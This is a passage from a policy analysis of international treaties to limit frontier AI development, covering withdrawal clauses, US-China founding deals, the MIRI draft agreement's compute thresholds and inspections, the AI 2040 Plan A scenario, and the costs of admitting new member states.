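Belfield suggests the club could offer China access to the chips it cannot buy now, but that would supply a rival with the hardware the agreement is supposed to limit. Renting out chips in members' data centres would be safer, because the club could cut off access later. Other proposals, including the middle-power treaty and the draft by Scher and colleagues, which provides for sanctions, call for withholding more than chips.

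Excluded states may also fight back. In the 1930s, as countries formed exclusive trading blocs, Britain secured preferential access to its empire and tried to undermine other countries' deals. States excluded from a chip club might likewise subsidise their own factories, and every new supplier would make future embargoes harder to enforce.

### When a state leaves

A two-party treaty ends if either party withdraws, but a larger one may survive. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys the exit terms of eight agreements, of which three have lost a party and a fourth may have.

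| Agreement | Parties | Notice required | Who left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 2 | 6 months | United States, 2002 | Ended |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 5 | 2 years | Japan, 1936 | Ended for all five |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | About 190 | 3 months | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) | Still in force |
| Paris climate agreement (2015) | About 195 | 1 year | United States, twice | Still in force |

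The number of parties does not fully explain the pattern. The naval treaty ended because its text let one party's notice terminate it for everyone. Its drafters could have let the other four continue, but they had a good reason not to, since Britain and the United States were unlikely to keep to their limits while Japan built freely.

A treaty can also remain in force but achieve little. When the United States left the Paris agreement, other countries' emission cuts were still worth making. But if the United States or China left a halt on superintelligence, the remaining members' restraint might be worth almost nothing, even if 188 states stayed. Much as with the Open Skies flights, the effect depends on which state leaves, and the departure of a state without large data centres would hardly matter.

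An agreement that can survive a departure also gives its members less reason to stay. The three states in Barrett's example stay because any departure would end the deal. If the deal would continue without one of them, that state could leave and keep most of the benefits. A two-party agreement is the most fragile kind because it ends when either party leaves, but for the same reason each party knows exactly what it would lose by leaving.

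Arms-control treaties usually let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Finke recommends such a clause, with four months' notice, for an agreement that caps training compute among NATO members and China, in case an outsider obtains enough chips to train at the cap. A large data centre can be built in about four months, so with a longer notice period, members might still be bound when the outsider started training.

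A short notice period is less suitable when the danger comes from a member. If China gave notice because it wanted to race, the United States would want as much warning as possible. In Gan's model, a cheating follower needs a year to catch up. Four months' notice would add usefully to that year, but only if inspectors could confirm that China kept to the limits until the notice ran out. Negotiators must judge whether an outsider is more likely to catch up or a member to change its mind. When an agreement includes more of the capable states, its members have less need to worry about outsiders, and the case for long notice is stronger.

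Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Finke cites the naval treaty's relative success and the disputes over withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile and Non-Proliferation treaties. The naval treaty is an odd precedent for this, because it allowed states to withdraw, and Japan did.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause if the other parties consent, if the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state may also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider overtaking the members might qualify. However, the parties must not have foreseen the change, and a state would struggle to show this because an outsider catching up is one of the first things negotiators would discuss.

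An agreement can also end because it has achieved its purpose, but none of the treaties Finke surveyed lists conditions for this. Under the proposed AI agreement, a new organisation would have five years to work out the conditions under which members could safely raise the cap. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

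A larger membership makes that decision harder. If each state had an independent 95% chance of accepting the conditions, two states would both accept 90% of the time, but NATO's 32 members and China would all accept only 18% of the time. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the members could decide instead, which would give the others less control over when the limits end. If the treaty still required unanimity, any one of the 33 could end limits that lapsed without agreement, or prolong limits that continued without it.

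## Starting with a few states and widening

Two states can agree on limits, and revise them, more easily than 33 or 190 can, but their agreement leaves every other capable state free to continue. Several proposals therefore start with the United States and China, or a slightly larger group, and add other states later. The argument is that only a few states are capable today and they can agree faster than the whole world could, that their checks can later cover other states, and that those states will join once the agreement works.

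### Few states and fast talks

Few states are capable of a violation now, since the United States and China are projected to have 78% of AI data-centre capacity in 2030, but more can become capable while the founders negotiate. On the trends described earlier, a state with a hundredth of the compute it needs for a violation would have enough in 2.3 years if it could keep buying chips. If the founders spent three years designing and testing their agreement, that state would already be capable by the time they bargained with it.

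The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best evidence that small groups agree quickly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled its text in Moscow in under two weeks, and more than 100 other states later signed it. A much larger conference took more than two years to negotiate the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. But the three governments were quick partly because they gave up on inspections. Underground tests were hard to detect from abroad, and the United States wanted seven inspections a year while the Soviet Union offered three, so the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

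Two states can also take years to agree, even when both want inspections. Scher and colleagues note that START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observed that Washington had issued no parallel statement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices and avoid anything resembling an arms-control deal. Such an exchange could start soon, but it would not create an inspection system for other states to join.

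### Neighbours' inspectors inside a world system

Argentina and Brazil show how two-party checks can become part of a near-universal system. In the 1980s both were enriching uranium, and neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their presidents visited each other's once-secret enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. In 1991 the two governments created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites.

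Later that year the two states and ABACC signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in 1994. The two inspectorates coordinate their visits and share some equipment, but each reaches its own conclusions. Argentina therefore has evidence collected partly by its own nationals, while the rest of the world can rely on the IAEA. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

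The transparency-security trade-off remained under this arrangement. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende plant to hide their design, and the IAEA had to negotiate what its inspectors could see. The neighbours had the advantage of working with the IAEA, which had already been operating for more than 30 years when their arrangement began. A US-China AI inspectorate would have no such world agency to work with, so it might have to grow into one.

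The nuclear inspections between Washington and Moscow never widened in this way. In 2020 the United States pressed China to join talks on what should follow New START, and China refused, pointing to its much smaller arsenal. Many of the inspection rules, such as those for monitoring the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory, also suited only American and Soviet forces. The founders of an AI agreement could make their checks easier to extend to new members by writing general rules, such as one covering every site with more than a certain number of chips.

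### Will other states join?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partly encouraging precedent for starting with a few states. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967 and opened the treaty for signature the next year, and almost every state eventually joined. But the states whose membership mattered most were among the slowest. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have. The founders of an AI agreement could not wait 24 years for such states to join.

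The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, expects incentives to make states join faster. Its Technical Governance Team would offer members technical help and supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters. Outsiders would get no advanced chips and would face import bans on their AI services. Small countries might still hesitate because the cost of monitoring outsiders is large relative to their economies, so the founders would pay most of it in the early years. The team also warns that reluctance could spread. Companies outside the agreement could undercut those inside it, which gives firms in undecided countries a reason to lobby against joining.

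A separate objection is that states should not have to accept rules they had no part in writing. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) finds that over 100 countries have no meaningful voice in AI governance. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that frameworks shaped by Western governments and companies often sideline the priorities of the Global Majority, the non-Western countries where most people live. A US-China agreement would include one non-Western country in writing the rules, but the others would still have no say. Besides being unfair, excluding them could weaken verification, because an agreement depends on customs records and site access that a resentful government can delay.

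The United Nations gives every state a seat, but progress there is slow. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, was asked how the UN could give poorer countries real power over AI's rules. She first conceded that the UN "is always the sum of 193 member states". The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends working on two tracks. The United States would use its dialogue with China to draft guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures, while countries with national AI institutes would collaborate on similar guidelines and on the technical capacity to verify. Those countries would then have some expertise before anyone asked them to join.

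### The order of admission

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom model states that differ in how much cooperation they want. In their model, a group that starts with the states that want the most and admits others as they become willing can end up cooperating more deeply than a group that includes everyone from the start.

In the earlier example, five states choosing a common number of inspections settled on 10 a year each, while the three most willing could agree on 30. Suppose those three start alone, and the other two later decide that joining, with 30 inspections and access to members' chips, is better than staying outside. The five states then have 150 inspections a year in total instead of 50.

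The newcomers might try to vote to lower the number after joining. They would lose with two votes out of five, but if two more reluctant states joined, they would have a majority of four out of seven. Founders can prevent this by requiring more than a simple majority to loosen the rules. The European Union does something similar by requiring each new member to adopt its existing body of law.

Most current AI proposals, however, start with the most capable states, whereas Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would admit the most willing first. The United States, which campaigned in September 2026 against new bodies to oversee AI, is capable but not especially willing. The middle-power treaty comes closer to starting with willing states, but its founders would have much less hardware to limit. If the most capable states insist on shallow rules at the start, later members will join a shallow agreement.

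### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed plan for widening is the draft that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect that a pause by the United States and China alone would also fail within a couple of years, so they want almost every state to join.

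An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would start with only the United States and China and could later add other states with significant power or leverage over AI. It would decide by consensus, so each member would have a veto. A technical body under the Council would keep the chip registers and coordinate inspections. Its director-general could change a technical limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

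Amendments to the treaty would also need only the Council's consensus. Scher and colleagues require few approvals so that the agreement can respond quickly as AI changes. But amendments would bind other members that had no vote on them. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it.

The draft sets limits on the computing operations (FLOP) used to train a model:

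| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Monitoring, approved methods only, and advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exemptions such as medical AI |

The ban would have covered some existing models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Members would also have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one, so a developer could not easily break the ban with a single unmonitored cluster. But the limit is so low that even a country with only one university cluster might need inspections, and Scher and colleagues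 concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort, and the technical body would share everything it learned with both. Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But that decision would have to be unanimous, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter because blocking a challenge inspection requires a three-quarters vote.

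If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Members could go further against a state or company trying to build superintelligence, using sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. They could act without the Council's prior approval, but the Council would review the action afterwards. These measures would apply to outsiders as well as members.

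Scher and colleagues also sketch a staged start, which they present as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would set up secure channels and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including data-centre locations. Other states could voluntarily start reporting in the same format. The United States and China would then negotiate limits and test their inspection methods before the full treaty took effect. The dialogue and incident channel agreed in September 2026 would fit into the early stages.

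### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, also begins with the United States and China. The scenario is called Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. As Gan summarises it, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Plan A lets general AI progress continue for several years under a shared limit, whereas the MIRI draft would stop it much earlier.

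Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, describes its verification in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can audit. If China has about 18% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, the missing 1.5% of its chips would be about 55,000. Alexander reports that the project estimates a secret programme with that 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two founding states could therefore tolerate some hidden chips, provided the agreement achieved its purpose in time.

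Other countries would join later as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", following the rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Alexander says their membership is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. Scher and colleagues, who expect others to catch up, would disagree. Who is right depends largely on whether outsiders can get chips. Cutting them off requires the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, so Plan A needs more than two governments from the start, even if only two make the decisions.

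The agreement also needs other countries to host data centres. In the scenario in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China builds new ones in Canada and the United States builds them in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, China and the United States would each expect the other to seize its data centres abroad, and would destroy its own chips there first.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, has since suggested starting with one country. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it, since Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. Gan's model only partly supports this, because in the model the follower still catches a paused leader within a year.

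Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that even the two founders could carry out the plan. Friedman thinks it assumes that the United States can command industry as China does, and that China can be as open to auditors as the United States is. Starting with only two states does not help if neither government can do what it promises.

### Admitting a third state, then fifty more

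A new member adds work for the existing members as well as for itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two founders, A and B, admit a third capable state, C, which has 400,000 H100s at 40 sites. Later they admit fifty states that each have 500 H100s at one site.

Each newcomer first makes a baseline declaration. The MIRI draft gives members 120 days to register their chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. If an inspection team needs a week for each state's records and a week for each site, C takes 41 team-weeks and the fifty small states take 100. The small states together have a sixteenth as many chips as C but take more than twice the work, because each has its own records and at least one site. Six teams could finish all fifty in 120 days, while two would be enough if ten states joined at a time.

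Inspectors then have to search for undeclared chips. Suppose sales records show that C bought 405,000 H100s, 5,000 more than it declared. The missing chips may have broken, or C's companies may own them legally in more than 300 separate lots of 16. They may also be in one hidden building, too small for satellites to identify reliably, where they could reach the banned $10^{24}$ FLOP in a little over two days. If 60 buildings looked suspicious, inspectors who visited 20 at random would have a one-in-three chance of finding the right one. The MIRI draft allows only 20 challenge inspections per member each year, so a new member would need a larger quota at first. Parties to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe accepted a larger quota for their first 120 days.

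C also has to trust monitoring hardware that it did not help design. It might trust the hardware because A and B are rivals and would not have planted a back door together. Otherwise it will want to take some devices apart. If one device in 100 were compromised, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one compromised device. If each of the fifty small states insisted on its own sample, they would take apart 15,000 devices, but with a shared laboratory they could all rely on one sample of 300. If C instead demanded that every device include one of C's own processors, A and B might have to refit millions of chips. Before building the devices, the founders could reduce this risk by letting likely members examine the design.

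C's own chips may need new equipment too. Scher and colleagues think that once engineers have developed security features, fitting them to existing chips could take one to two years if inspectors already know where the chips are. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or make sure the chips were off.

The members must next decide who sees the findings. If every government could read every report, each of the 53 states would expose its data centres to 52 others. Under the MIRI draft, only A and B would be sure of seeing everything. C could reasonably object to opening its sites to two rivals without seeing the reports on theirs. If C had the same access, three governments would see everything, and the fifty small states might accept a verdict on each member without the underlying evidence.

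Voting rights raise a similar problem. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* distinguishes unanimity, majority voting and weighted voting. Suppose each state has an independent 90% chance of supporting a sensible change to the rules. If only A and B had vetoes, the change would pass 81% of the time. Adding C's veto would lower that to 73%, and giving all 53 states vetoes would lower it to 0.4%. Under simple majority voting, the fifty small states could outvote the three that have nearly all the chips.

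The members could instead require the consent of A, B and C plus a majority of the other fifty. The chance of approval would still be about 73%, because a majority of the fifty would almost always agree. The real figure might be lower because small states often vote in blocs, but this rule would give them a say that the MIRI draft does not.

C's terms also depend on when it joins. If it is still far from being able to build dangerous AI alone, it has more to gain from the founders' chips and may accept a smaller role. Once it has nearly caught up, it can demand a veto. The founders therefore have a reason to bring C into the talks before they finish their own agreement, even though a third negotiator will slow them down.
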